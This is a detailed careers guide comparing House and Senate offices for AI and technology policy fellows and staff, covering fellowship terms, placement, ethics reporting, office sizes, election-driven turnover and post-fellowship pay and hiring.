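# Choosing between House and Senate offices as an AI or technology policy fellow or staffer

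## How congressional offices are organised and how fellows join them

The United States Congress makes federal law through two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and a bill has to pass both before it goes to the President. The House has 435 voting members, called Representatives, each elected by one district every two years. The Senate has 100 members, two for each state, who serve staggered six-year terms, so about a third of the seats are up for election every two years. Members of both chambers depend on staff to research policy, draft bills, prepare hearings and advise them on votes, and AI is now one of the subjects those staff cover.

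### Offices and the people in them

Each member runs a personal office, with staff in Washington and in the home district or state. A chief of staff manages the office, and under the chief a legislative director leads the policy staff. For example, in April 2026 Puerto Rico's Resident Commissioner, a House member who cannot vote on the final passage of bills, advertised for a legislative director in the House's job bulletin, HVAPS's *Member and Committee Openings* (2026). The director would advise him on every policy area and report directly to the chief of staff. Most of a director's team are legislative assistants, who each handle a portfolio of subjects such as technology, trade and health. More junior staff answer constituents' letters and calls.

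Much of the detailed work on bills happens in committees, groups of members with authority over particular subjects and agencies. Committees hold hearings, as well as meetings called markups, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. The party with more seats in the chamber is the majority, and one of its members chairs each committee. The minority's lead member on a committee is the ranking member. Each side has its own staff, usually a staff director with counsels and policy specialists underneath. Under the Senate rule reprinted on the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), the chair supervises the committee's staff, except that minority staff answer to the ranking minority Senator. Someone with an offer from "the Commerce Committee" therefore needs to know which side made it, because that determines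 who their boss would be. If an election changes which party controls the chamber, a majority staff job can become a minority one, or the reverse.

### Staff jobs and fellowships

Each office hires its own staff and pays them from public money. In the House, each member decides pay, leave and telework within the limits of the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023), which the committee last updated in June 2026. House offices can offer quite different terms, so an applicant should ask each one for its leave and telework policies in writing.

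According to *Internships in Congressional Offices* (Eckman, 2025), fellows work in an office temporarily, typically through an established graduate-level or mid-career programme, and are often paid by a sponsor outside Congress. Offices can recruit from these programmes but do not usually create their own fellowships. Fellows' daily work is much like a staffer's, but ethics rules forbid an office from topping up a TechCongress fellow's stipend.

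Two programmes matter most for AI and technology policy. TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists only in Congress. *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* sets out the terms for its mid-career fellows, and *How to host a fellow* describes its early-career level, the Congressional Innovation Fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, also a non-profit, places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* and a shorter notice from Rutgers give its terms for 2027.

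| | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year, January to December 2027 for senior fellows | 12 months, with a possible second term |
| Is Congress a separate track? | Congress is the only destination | Yes, alongside executive-branch and think-tank tracks |
| Levels that can go to Congress | Fellow: typically 2–5 years' experience, or a recent master's or PhD. Senior fellow: at least 8 years | Fellow: typically 3 or more years' experience, or a PhD. Senior fellow: typically 12 or more |
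| Pay | $100,600 for senior fellows | $130,000 for fellows, $190,000 or more for senior fellows |
| Other money | For senior fellows, a health insurance supplement of up to $425 a month, and up to $2,000 each for relocation, travel and the first month's housing | $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development, up to $3,000 for relocation |
| Who can apply | For the senior fellowship, US citizens, and people with or eligible for DACA (protection for some immigrants who arrived as children) | Anyone eligible to work in the United States |
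| Training | Three weeks of orientation in January | Ten weeks, remote and part-time, January to March |

Horizon also has a six-month junior fellowship for people with less than three years' experience and no PhD, which pays at a rate of $78,000 a year. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so of the two programmes, only TechCongress is open to a recent graduate without a PhD who wants to work in Congress.

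Horizon pays much more than TechCongress in the middle of the range. A candidate with nine years' experience would get $130,000 from Horizon and $100,600 from TechCongress. But TechCongress fellows start about half a year earlier. TechCongress has closed applications for January 2027 and will open applications for January 2028 in summer 2027. Horizon set a deadline of 30 August 2026 for its 2027 cohort.

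### A TechCongress placement, step by step

TechCongress admits fellows before finding them a host office, so they arrive in Washington without knowing where they will work. In January 2026, 16 fellows began three weeks of orientation (TechCongress, 2026). They studied committee jurisdictions and how a bill becomes law, practised writing memos, learned to plan a hearing, and heard from former House and Senate fellows. They finished with a launch event on Capitol Hill on 29 January, where they met staff from offices that might want a fellow.

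Around the same time, TechCongress emails House and Senate offices and committees with the fellows' names, biographies and contact details. An office that can take a fellow then writes to the people it wants to meet, or asks TechCongress for an introduction. Fellows also approach offices themselves. Each office interviews in its own way, and TechCongress encourages fellows to use the interviews to judge the office's priorities, politics and working style.

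According to the guidance for hosts, placement takes about two and a half weeks, but in the 2026 account it runs through February and March. The longer period is the safer assumption for anyone planning a year around it.

An office can make an offer without approval from TechCongress or the House or Senate administration. It can host only one TechCongress fellow, so it makes one offer at a time and moves to its next choice if the first fellow declines. Once a fellow accepts, the office arranges a badge and an email address as it would for a new employee. TechCongress does not require supervisors to check in with it after that.

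TechCongress does not place fellows in the same office in consecutive years, because ethics rules bar fellows from replacing the work of a regular employee. Senator Ben Ray Luján's office and the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee both hosted fellows in 2025, so neither would ordinarily have been open to the 2026 cohort. A fellow drawing up a shortlist should start by crossing off the previous year's hosts. Fellows interested in a committee may also want to ask TechCongress whether a placement with the minority staff rules out the majority staff the following year.

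### How far the fellow chooses the chamber

Fellows formally choose between the House and the Senate themselves. TechCongress does not assign fellows to either chamber, and Horizon's applicants commit to a congressional track without committing to a chamber. Horizon's fellows decide which hosts to pursue during a matching period in April and May, and most receive several offers, according to a Horizon notice published by Binghamton University. Fellows in the American Political Science Association's (APSA) older program also select their own placements, according to APSA's *Congressional Fellowship Placements*.

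Fellows choose among the offers they receive, which depend on several things outside their control. An office must have room for a fellow that year, and it may already have one from another programme. APSA's fellows often settle their placements in December or early January, weeks before the TechCongress email goes out. TechCongress also sends equal numbers of fellows to Democratic and Republican offices, so a cohort of 16 has eight places with each party. It announces no such split between the chambers, so working for only one party limits a fellow's options more than working in only one chamber.

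Offices interview on their own schedules, so a good House office may want an answer before a Senate office has held its first interview. Holding out for the Senate also rules out 435 of the 535 personal offices. The fellows best placed to choose are those who decide before interviews begin which offices, in either chamber, they would accept immediately. A fellow who gets an early offer can ask that office how long it will wait, and ask the slower office whether it has room for a fellow this year, because some offices take meetings before they have settled that.

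### Rules on fellows in each chamber

The chambers differ most in paperwork. TechCongress tells Senate offices to register a fellow within 30 days of the start date and to report quarterly after that. The instructions on the Senate Select Committee on Ethics form are slightly different. The supervising Senator must report within a week of the fellow completing more than four weeks of service, then on the last day of each calendar quarter, and again within a week of the fellow's departure. This applies to anyone who works at least eight hours a week and is paid for that work from outside the government. For a fellow who starts on 22 February 2027, the first report would be due around 29 March and the first quarterly report on 31 March.

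Each initial and quarterly report names the sponsor and gives the fellow's hours and rate of pay. The Senator and the fellow both sign it, and the Senate's Office of Public Records makes it available to anyone who asks. A fellow who will work full-time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct as an employee would, under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*.

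Better-paid fellows must also file a public report on their finances. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) set the salary threshold at $132,552 in its guide for office administrators, and it has since risen with federal pay. A Horizon senior fellow on $190,000 would have to file, but a TechCongress senior fellow on $100,600 would not. A Horizon fellow on $130,000, with another $17,000 in place of benefits, is close enough to the threshold to ask the committee before accepting.

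The House has no equivalent register. Its handbook strongly encourages offices to sign a written agreement with each fellow about the terms of service, but the section on fellows does not require offices to report a fellow's presence, sponsor or pay. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023) treats fellows on House committees the same way. The House has lacked a register since at least the pandemic, when Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told a House committee that the chamber kept no records on fellows at all (Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*). TechCongress's director also wanted a register, but for a different reason. *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) requests a public list of fellows and their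 expertise so that congressional staff can find the experts already in the building.

Fellows do not count against the staff limits for Representatives' offices or House committees. A Representative may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, such as part-time or temporary workers, and the Speaker sets a separate ceiling for each committee. A full House office can therefore still take a fellow, though it would need a free slot to hire that fellow afterwards. Fellows cannot receive House benefits, and the office cannot use its official funds to pay for their work travel. Before travelling to the district with the office, a fellow may want to check whether the sponsor will pay.

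The two chambers differ much less in their conduct rules for fellows. Under the House Ethics Manual, as quoted by Eckman, paid fellows must follow the rules that apply to House employees. POGO's *insidious and totally legal way that industry has infiltrated congress* notes that both chambers also tell offices to keep fellows away from work that would benefit the fellows' sponsors.

Senate offices do not always file the forms either. Stretton reported that POGO examined 2,014 Senate forms going back to 1988 and found that about 16% of the report forms did not give the source of the fellow's pay. In one fellowship programme, 76% of the alumni who had worked in Senate offices had no paperwork on file. A Senate fellow should ask in the first week who in the office handles the form, because a missing report makes the fellow's funding look concealed even if nobody meant to hide it.

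### The dispute over outside funding

Critics object that a donor who pays for a fellow buys influence over the laws the fellow works on. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made this argument about Horizon, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Many members of that movement think advanced AI could be catastrophic and favour limits on chip exports to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Stretton told the newspaper that such placements are a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology, has donors of many views, and lets only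 the hosts direct fellows' work. The newspaper did not establish that the fellow had any part in the bill, and Banks's office did not answer when asked.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit to the sponsor. Stretton's testimony included a clearer case, in which Sandia National Laboratories paid the salary of a fellow on the Senate energy committee while the committee worked on a bill that affected the national laboratories. Horizon's donors stand to gain a policy they favour, which the ethics rules address far less clearly than a financial interest. Fellows in either chamber can expect colleagues or reporters to ask about this, and do well to agree in writing with their host at the start which subjects are off limits. In the House, the written agreement that the handbook recommends is the natural place to record this.

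## Comparing the daily work: staff size, portfolio and pace

A House personal office deals with nearly the same range of subjects as a Senate one, but with about a third of the Washington staff. Members of both chambers vote on defence, taxes, health, farming and technology, and their constituents write to them about all of it. Each House staffer therefore tends to cover more subjects. This is less true of fellows, who arrive as specialists, and even less true of committee staff.

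### How many people share the work

Neither chamber publishes a headcount for each office, so analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) count names in the staff telephone directories. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, found an average of about 15 people per House office. For the Senate, Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, counted 4,162 people across 100 offices, or about 42 each. Directories can miss new staff and still list people who have left, but such errors could hardly produce a gap this large. The budgets below come from the CRS report *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025).

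| Personal office | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff in Washington | 8.4 (2023) | 25.1 (2022) |
| Average staff in the district or state | 6.7 (2023) | 16.6 (2022) |
| Average yearly budget | $1.93 million (2025) | $4.66 million (fiscal year 2026) |
| Range of budgets | $1.85–2.09 million | $4.30–6.62 million |

Each House member's office allowance rose by 21% in 2022, but the average office grew only from 14.4 people in 2021 to 15.2 in 2023. House offices are similar in size because they all have the same cap on permanent staff.

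Senate offices vary more, because part of their budget depends on the state's population. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-38* sets out the formula for fiscal year 2026. The allowance for administrative and clerical staff ranges from $3.49 million in states with fewer than five million people to $5.50 million in the largest states. Every Senator also gets the same $677,100 for three legislative positions and can move money between the two allowances. The report's figures for each state were preliminary, but Congress later enacted the same total of $645.4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

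Senate office budgets rise far more slowly than state population. A California Senator gets 54% more than a Delaware Senator but represents nearly 40 times as many people. Small-state Senators therefore have the most staff time to spare for policy. North Dakota's only Representative, Julie Fedorchak, has the same constituents as each of the state's Senators, but each of those Senators has a budget of $4.32 million, more than twice what any House member received in 2025.

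### Subjects per person

A small House office might have eight people in Washington: a chief of staff, a scheduler, a press secretary, a staff assistant at the front desk, a correspondent who answers letters, a legislative director and two legislative assistants. If the office divided its policy work into 18 subjects, each legislative assistant would cover nine, or six if the legislative director took an equal share.

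A large Senate office might have 30 people in Washington, nine of them with portfolios, so each would cover two subjects. These staffing numbers are illustrative, and a candidate can redo the calculation with an office's real ones. If staffers split the week evenly among their subjects, a House staffer with six would spend less than a day on technology, while a Senate staffer with two would spend half the week on it.

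Senators have some extra work. Only the Senate votes on treaties and presidential appointments, and Senators sit on more committees than Representatives, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a 2026 guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But even if this work raised the Senate office's load from 18 subjects to 24, each person would still cover fewer than three.

80,000 Hours points out that staff with "mile-wide" portfolios learn quickly about many issues, though they may struggle to focus on the one they care about most. A broad portfolio could suit a technologist who wants a general career in Congress, but it would frustrate someone who already knows export controls well and wants to spend the year on them.

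A fellow also makes a bigger difference to a small team. In the example above, one extra person adds a third to the House office's legislative staff, but only a ninth to the Senate office's. The House office has more to gain from giving fellows substantive work, and more reason to assign them subjects unrelated to technology.

### Hours, interruptions and access to the member

80,000 Hours has the impression that weeks of more than 60 hours are common when Congress is in session, but this is not a survey result and does not compare the chambers. Hours also differ by office. APSA's *fellowship faqs* mention fellows who had to leave at a set time each day and still found placements that could accommodate them. Choosing a chamber for its hours without asking the particular office would be a mistake.

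The committees a member sits on can matter more than the chamber. Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent 2025 on Senator Ben Ray Luján's team for the Senate Commerce Committee, which held a hearing or markup almost every week. She recalls in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that each one the Senator planned to attend took two to five days of preparation. She and her colleagues researched the topic and witnesses, met interest groups, and wrote questions to fit his five minutes. Halfway through the year, her committee was on its twelfth markup, while another fellow's had yet to hold its first.

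News also interrupted her work. One morning, a flood in New Mexico meant she had to rewrite hearing questions while brushing her teeth. During recess, when members leave Washington, the meetings stopped and she could work on longer projects. Even with a larger staff, she was still interrupted, but mostly by news about the subjects her team covered. A House staffer with six subjects has to respond to more kinds of news.

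Junior staff handle most constituent mail. In small House offices, legislative assistants often answer some letters themselves, while a large Senate office can leave most of them to legislative correspondents. But Senators from populous states hear from far more people, so a junior job with a California Senator could involve more mail than one with a Representative.

Small offices usually have fewer people between a staffer and the member. In the House example, a legislative assistant's memo might pass through only the director and the chief of staff. A Senate office may add a deputy director or a senior adviser on the subject. Senate staffers can still have direct access to the member, as Nickelson did when he worked with Luján on his technical policy positions.

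The best evidence on how offices treat fellows is old. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors but did not compare the chambers. One supervisor said newcomers often fantasize about talking with the Senator every day. One fellow said everyone was too busy to teach deliberately, so he or she learned by taking on colleagues' tasks. Others worked in offices where staff competed for credit with the boss. Many of the fellows still took on substantial work within two months. A candidate who needs close instruction should look for a supervisor with time to give it, in either chamber.

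### What the 2026 fellows are working on

The 2026 TechCongress cohort offers a small test of the idea that House portfolios are broader. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* gives the hosts and subjects of 15 fellows. Five work in Senate personal offices, five in House personal offices and five for House committees. None works for a Senate committee. Four of the personal-office placements show how much portfolios vary:

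| Host | Chamber | Fellow's listed portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Matt Van Epps | House | Science, space and technology; cybersecurity; energy and natural resources; environment; financial services and trade; education |
| Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | House | Emerging technology, including data centres and AI regulation; AI use and ethics; automation and the future of work; data privacy |
| Sen. Brian Schatz | Senate | AI governance; online safety; data privacy; modernising the Senate |
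| Sen. Eric Schmitt | Senate | AI and emerging technologies for national security |

Van Epps's fellow has the kind of portfolio that the arithmetic predicts for a House office, but Ocasio-Cortez's fellow has a more specialised one, similar to that of Schatz's fellow. The other House fellows are mostly fairly specialised too. Representative Lori Trahan's fellow works on consumer protection, mainly privacy, Fedorchak's on AI and energy, and Representative Doris Matsui's on energy, environment and technology.

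Only two of the ten personal-office fellows, those with Van Epps and Matsui, list a subject as far from technology as environment or education, and both are in the House. That fits the rule, but it is weak evidence, because chance alone would put both in the House about 22% of the time. Van Epps also won his seat in a special election in December 2025, so his office was only weeks old when fellows began looking for placements. A new office with gaps to fill might give a fellow a broad portfolio in either chamber.

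The descriptions are also short announcements from early in the fellowships, and they don't show how much time each subject takes. The previous year's list, TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, adds four fellows in personal offices in each chamber. All eight worked on some kind of technology, but the House portfolios included electricity grids and trade, while the Senate ones stayed closer to AI, competition, science and telecommunications.

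Fellows probably avoid the broadest portfolios because offices take them on for particular expertise. In Shorr's interviews, seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow depended on the member's committee assignments. A Representative on a committee that handles privacy has good reason to give a privacy specialist that subject and leave farming to the permanent staff. TechCongress strongly encourages fellows to work on technology but lets each fellow and office agree on a wider portfolio. A paid legislative assistant has less room to negotiate, because the office's staff have to cover every subject between them. The small size of House offices is therefore a bigger concern for someone with a staff offer than for a fellow.

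Some offices appear on both lists, despite TechCongress's general policy against an office hosting fellows two years running. Senator Mike Rounds hosted fellows in both 2025 and 2026, as did the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and of the House select committee on competition with China. A fellow interested in one of last year's hosts should ask before ruling it out.

### Why committee jobs differ less

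Committee staff cover only what falls within their committee's jurisdiction, so the size of a member's personal office hardly matters to their work. They have little or no constituent mail. In both chambers, they work mainly on hearings, investigations and bills. The House and Senate have almost the same number of committee staff. Petersen counted 1,170 in the House in 2023, and Petersen and Wolanin counted 1,194 in the Senate in 2022.

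Individual committees vary much more. The House Science Committee had 44 staff and House Energy and Commerce had 88, while Senate Commerce had 71. The two Armed Services Committees were nearly equal, with 56 in the House and 52 in the Senate. Senate Judiciary had 136 staff and House Judiciary had 70, but the Senate committee also vets judicial nominees. These totals combine majority and minority staff, so a new arrival joins a team smaller than the total.

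Senate committee staffs may have grown since then. Congress raised the main account that funds the committees by 17.6% for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee said the increase was meant to bring funding closer to what the Senate had already authorised, so it may not add many jobs.

Most of the 2026 committee fellows have focused technology portfolios. The fellow with the Foreign Affairs majority works on export controls and semiconductors, and the one with the House Judiciary minority works on AI, intellectual property, antitrust and surveillance. But a placement with a well-known committee does not guarantee policy work. The fellow at House Appropriations is helping to track the full committee's public proceedings and modernise how the committee runs. That placement could suit someone who builds software much better than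 someone who hoped to influence spending on AI.

### Security clearances

Some work on AI and national security involves classified material, which staff can see only with a security clearance. Most jobs in Congress do not require one. The jobs that do are mainly on the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees, though some personal-office staff also have clearances. A fellow without a clearance can still work on public bills, open hearings and published export rules, but may have to leave the room when the discussion turns to intelligence.

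Only US citizens can get a clearance, according to 80,000 Hours. This matters for Horizon fellows in particular, since the programme accepts anyone eligible to work in the United States. For White House jobs, the process can take from months to more than a year, according to the same guide. If a congressional clearance took as long, a fellow who applied in February might leave before receiving it.

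The House and the Senate run their own security clearance systems, and an office that can sponsor clearances for permanent staff may not be able to do so for fellows. Before accepting a national security portfolio, a fellow should ask the office to check with its chamber's security staff whether it can sponsor a fellow, at what level, and whether it has an open clearance slot. Anyone who already holds a clearance should ask whether it will carry over. If the work depends on a clearance, a promise to settle these questions after the fellow arrives is not enough.

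### Questions to ask at interview

Candidates can put the same questions to House and Senate offices and compare the answers.

- Which subjects would be mine, and who handles them now? An office that cannot name the subjects may not have decided why it wants another person. If the last person to cover them has just left, ask when a replacement will start. One fellow in Shorr's study filled in for a departed colleague until the office hired someone.
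- What did your last fellow or new legislative assistant produce? Seven of the ten fellows in 2018 worked on letters to agencies or companies and six on hearings, but only two on bills. A fellow who never drafted a bill is therefore no cause for alarm. Be more careful if nobody can point to a letter, a hearing memo or a meeting that the person led.
- Who would supervise me, and who edits a memo before the member reads it? Two supervisors who disagree about priorities can be worse than one who is busy. It is a bad sign if the interviewer has to guess.
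- When did someone at my level last brief the member in person? "All the time" deserves a follow-up question about the most recent occasion. If only the chief of staff ever speaks to the member, expect to find out second-hand what happened to your advice.
- How much time would I spend on mail, phones and other people's subjects? Some is normal, especially in a small office. An office that will not give even a rough share for a technology fellow may be short of general staff.
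- When did people go home last week, and was Congress in session? A quiet week in recess says little about the job. Someone with fixed commitments should describe them before accepting and ask for a clear yes or no.

Former fellows and staff can often answer these questions more freely than the person doing the hiring. If an office promises a narrow AI portfolio but its last fellow spent the year on six unrelated subjects, a candidate can ask what has changed.

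## Planning for elections, staff turnover and the next job

People who work in Congress can lose a job, or get a better one, for reasons unrelated to their performance. A member's personal office closes when the member leaves, and a party that loses its majority has to cut its committee staff. When a colleague leaves, the office loses expertise but has a post to fill.

Paid staff can lose their salaries in the first two cases. A fellow's outside stipend should continue after an election, but the fellow may need a new host office or may lose the chance of a staff job.

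Six-year terms make Senate offices somewhat steadier than House offices, but how much steadier depends heavily on when the senator's seat is next on the ballot.

### How often members leave

By mid-September 2026, 83 House seats (19%) and 16 Senate seats (16%) were certain to have a different member than at the start of 2025, according to NPR's *A tumultuous congressional primary season closes with record departures and defeats* (2026). NPR counted members who had died, resigned, decided not to run again or lost a primary.

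The gap grew in November. An Associated Press (AP) count puts the departures at 25% of the House and 19% of the Senate (ABC News, *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats*, 2026). AP counted members who lost or did not run again, so its figures do not exactly match NPR's.

*Congress Is Headed for a Massive Turnover* (de Guzman and Jeyaretnam, 2026) notes that only 35 Senate seats were on the ballot in 2026. All 19 departing senators held one of those seats, so 54% of the seats will have a new senator, more than twice the House rate. That year, a job with a senator whose seat was up was much riskier than a job with a typical House member, while a job with any other senator was much safer.

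Over six years, the risk of a member leaving may differ less between the House and Senate than the length of a Senate term suggests. If a quarter of House members left at each of three elections, about 58% of the original members would be gone. However, 2026 was an exceptional year, and the Senate has had less turnover since 2017. According to NPR, almost two-thirds of current senators have been in office since President Trump's first term began that year, compared with 44% of representatives.

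Senators can also leave before their terms end. In September, NPR described Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn as favourites to become governors of their states. Their Senate seats were not up for election, but they would have to resign from the Senate if they became governors. Anyone with an offer from either office should check who will hold the seat in 2027.

New House members are a particular risk for staff who hope to stay for years. In *How “wave babies” took over Congress*, Radcliffe and Marriner (2026) found that 60% of first-term members in their data went on to win four elections in a row, but only 37% of those who had never held elected office and first won in a wave year, when one party makes large gains. The risk hardly matters to a one-year fellow, because a member who takes office in January 2027 will normally serve until January 2029.

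### What a new majority does to committee jobs

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. By 4 December, they had 260 House seats, with two races still uncalled (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). In the Senate, they went from 47 seats (Stanton and Bickerton, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, 2026) to a final total of 56 (Deccan Chronicle, *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority*, 2026).

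When party control of a chamber changes, personal offices keep their budgets, but some committee staff money shifts to the new majority. By custom, the House majority gets about two-thirds of a committee's staff money. If the 88 staff that House Energy and Commerce had in 2023 were split that way, the majority would have about 59 and the minority about 29. A change of control would then eliminate about 30 jobs for the party losing the majority and open about 30 for the party gaining it. The Senate usually divides committee money more in line with each party's share of seats, so the shift there tends to be smaller.

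Even staff whose party keeps control can lose their jobs when a new chair or ranking member wants a different team. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Committees, 2006-2016* that a change in committee leadership can end jobs abruptly, and it gives the same warning for Senate committees.

A shrinking minority staff may especially welcome a fellow, who costs it nothing in salary, but it is unlikely to have a paid job to offer afterwards. The 2026 TechCongress fellow with the House Foreign Affairs majority is finishing just as that staff becomes the minority. The fellow with the House Judiciary minority has better timing, because that staff is becoming the majority. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Job Opportunities* (2025), a page last updated the day after the election, invites applications from counsels and policy specialists for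 the new Congress.

### The 2028 election and the work before it

| Member | Next regular election | Current or new term ends |
|---|---|---|
| Any Representative | November 2028 | January 2029 |
| Senator who won a full term in 2022 | November 2028 | January 2029 |
| Senator who won a full term in 2024 | November 2030 | January 2031 |
| Senator who won a full term in 2026 | November 2032 | January 2033 |

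Ohio and Florida are exceptions because both held special elections in 2026 to fill the rest of a term, so those seats are up again in 2028. It is safer to ask when a senator's term ends than when the senator last won.

A one-year fellowship that starts in January 2027 ends about ten months before the 2028 election. A two-year fellowship starting then would cover the whole campaign and end in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. A Horizon fellow who starts in summer 2027 would finish a first term in the middle of the campaign, and a second term would last until summer 2029.

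A member's departure can become clear well before election day. In the 2026 cycle, retirement announcements came earlier than ever, according to NPR, and the first incumbent lost a primary in March. A 2027 fellow could therefore learn in the autumn that their member is leaving, just when the fellow was hoping to discuss a staff job. Thirteen members lost primaries in 2026, so a member can lose their seat even when it is safe for their party.

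In 2028, every House office will be in campaign season, along with about a third of Senate offices. Members who are running spend more time at home. Congress usually holds fewer votes and hearings in the autumn, and policy staff write more about what the member has already done. Some colleagues take leave to work on campaigns. A fellow with a bill that needs the member's attention should try to get decisions before the summer.

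A senator with no race until 2030 or 2032 has more time for legislation that moves slowly, unless they are running for another office. But elections still affect these offices, because the whole Senate slows down before an election and bills also need to pass the House.

Campaign work must stay separate from official work in both chambers. Fellows should decline campaign tasks during office hours and ask their sponsor before volunteering on their own time.

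### How long staff stay in each job

The Congressional Research Service has used official pay records in two studies of how long staff stay in particular jobs, one covering House staff and the other Senators' offices. For 31 March of each year from 2006 to 2016, the analysts calculated how long everyone with at least a week's service had been in the same position without a break.

| Position | House median, years | Senate median, years | House staff under one year in post | Senate staff under one year in post |
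|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent | 0.8 | 1.0 | 61% | 58% |
| Legislative assistant | 1.2 | 1.5 | 41% | 35% |
| Counsel | 1.1 | 1.5 | 45% | 38% |
| Legislative director | 1.7 | 2.1 | 34% | 26% |
| Chief of staff | 2.8 | 2.5 | 22% | 21% |

In figures that are now a decade old, Senate legislative assistants had typically been in their jobs about four months longer than House ones. That is a small advantage, and House chiefs of staff had typically been in their jobs longer than Senate ones.

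The 1.2-year figure for House legislative assistants comes from studies of people who were still in their jobs, so it doesn't show how long the typical assistant stays before quitting. Many of those people stayed longer, and time in the job was counted from zero again after a promotion. An office where legislative assistants often become legislative directors would look unstable in these figures, but it could be a very good place to start a career.

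The same departure can hurt a small office more. In the earlier example, one resignation would leave a third of the House office's subjects uncovered, compared with a ninth of the Senate office's. The office also loses someone who knows why the member supported a bill, which lobbyists to trust and what the committee has already rejected.

Staff turnover can leave a fellow with more responsibility than anyone planned and less help. In the House, 41% of legislative assistants have been in the role for less than a year. An office with two of them therefore has about a 65% chance that at least one is that new, if the two are independent. By autumn, a fellow may have been in the office longer than a colleague.

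But turnover also creates most of the openings, particularly in House offices that have reached their staff limit.

### Pay after a fellowship

Median pay for House legislative correspondents in 2024 was $66,866 in 2025 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024*. The median was $78,605 for legislative assistants, $86,466 for senior legislative assistants and $120,715 for legislative directors.

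Most fellows who become legislative assistants should expect a pay cut. At the median salary for that job, a TechCongress senior fellow on $100,600 would lose 22% and a Horizon fellow on $130,000 would lose 40%. The Horizon fellow would earn less even as a legislative director. Staff benefits make up some of the difference, but anyone with rent or childcare to pay should work out the remaining gap before accepting the fellowship.

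*Staff Pay, Selected Positions in Senators' Offices, FY2001-FY2023* (Petersen 2024) covers pay for similar positions in the Senate, and the U.S. Senate employment office refers applicants to it. Its data end a year before the House figures, so a candidate comparing the two should first convert both to the same year's dollars.

An office's own pay records are more useful than a median. The House publishes them every quarter and the Senate twice a year. A candidate can use them to see what an office paid the last person in the job and how many legislative assistants it has had since the member took office.

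### How many fellows become staff

TechCongress reported in 2025 that 30 (24%) of the 123 fellows it had placed had become full-time congressional staff. If the 123 included the 14 fellows who were still serving, the rate among those who had finished was about 28%. When the programme had placed 65 fellows, one news report said 15 had moved into full-time roles and another said about 20. The programme's goal at the time was for one in three fellows to do so.

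Horizon's figures are much higher, but they count more kinds of job. Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a copy of the programme's recruitment notice, says more than 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. Those roles include jobs at federal agencies, and many Horizon fellows never work in Congress. The notice puts the figure at 100% when it includes alumni who went on to graduate programmes.

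Horizon's 90% therefore does not measure the chance that a fellow who wants to stay in Congress will do so. The TechCongress figure is more useful for that purpose, although it does not show how many fellows wanted to stay or how many got jobs in their host offices. Neither programme splits its results by chamber, so these figures give no reason to prefer the House or the Senate.

Fellows can work in the other chamber after their first placement. Joel Burke, a 2022 TechCongress fellow, worked for Representative August Pfluger in the House and has also worked for Senator Mike Rounds, where he helped with AI legislation and amendments to the annual defence bill.

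Immigration status can prevent a fellow from moving into a paid House job. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *New Member Resume Bank*, paid House jobs in the continental United States are open to citizens, other US nationals, permanent residents who are seeking citizenship, and refugees and people with asylum who have declared that they intend to become citizens. People who have only a work visa or DACA are not eligible, though some of them can be fellows. They should ask a Senate office about its rules before counting on a job there.

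### Hiring for the Congress that begins in January 2027

The incoming Senate class is on track to be the largest since 1946 and the House class the largest since 1992, according to *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction* (Green and Hunter, 2026). Each new member has to staff an office. At average staffing levels, the 110 House and 19 Senate offices changing hands have about 1,400 jobs in Washington and another 1,000 or so in districts and states. This estimate is consistent with *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* (Newhouse, 2026).

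Democratic offices have more openings than Republican ones. By 18 November, Radcliffe and Marriner had counted 75 Republicans leaving their House seats and 32 new ones arriving. That means about 360 fewer Washington jobs in Republican House offices, and committee cuts will add to the losses. Offices rarely hire from the other party, so a Republican technologist may be competing with people who have ten years of experience in Congress. Democratic offices have fewer experienced staff to hire from, but former agency employees are applying for those jobs too.

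The House runs a separate résumé bank for each party's new members. Applicants pay for their own interview travel and relocation. A résumé bank is a sensible start, but applicants also need contacts. In *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, Moore (2021) objected that some offices advertise without naming themselves, which makes suitable jobs hard to find for anyone without a network in Congress. A fellow already working there can ask colleagues which office placed the advertisement.

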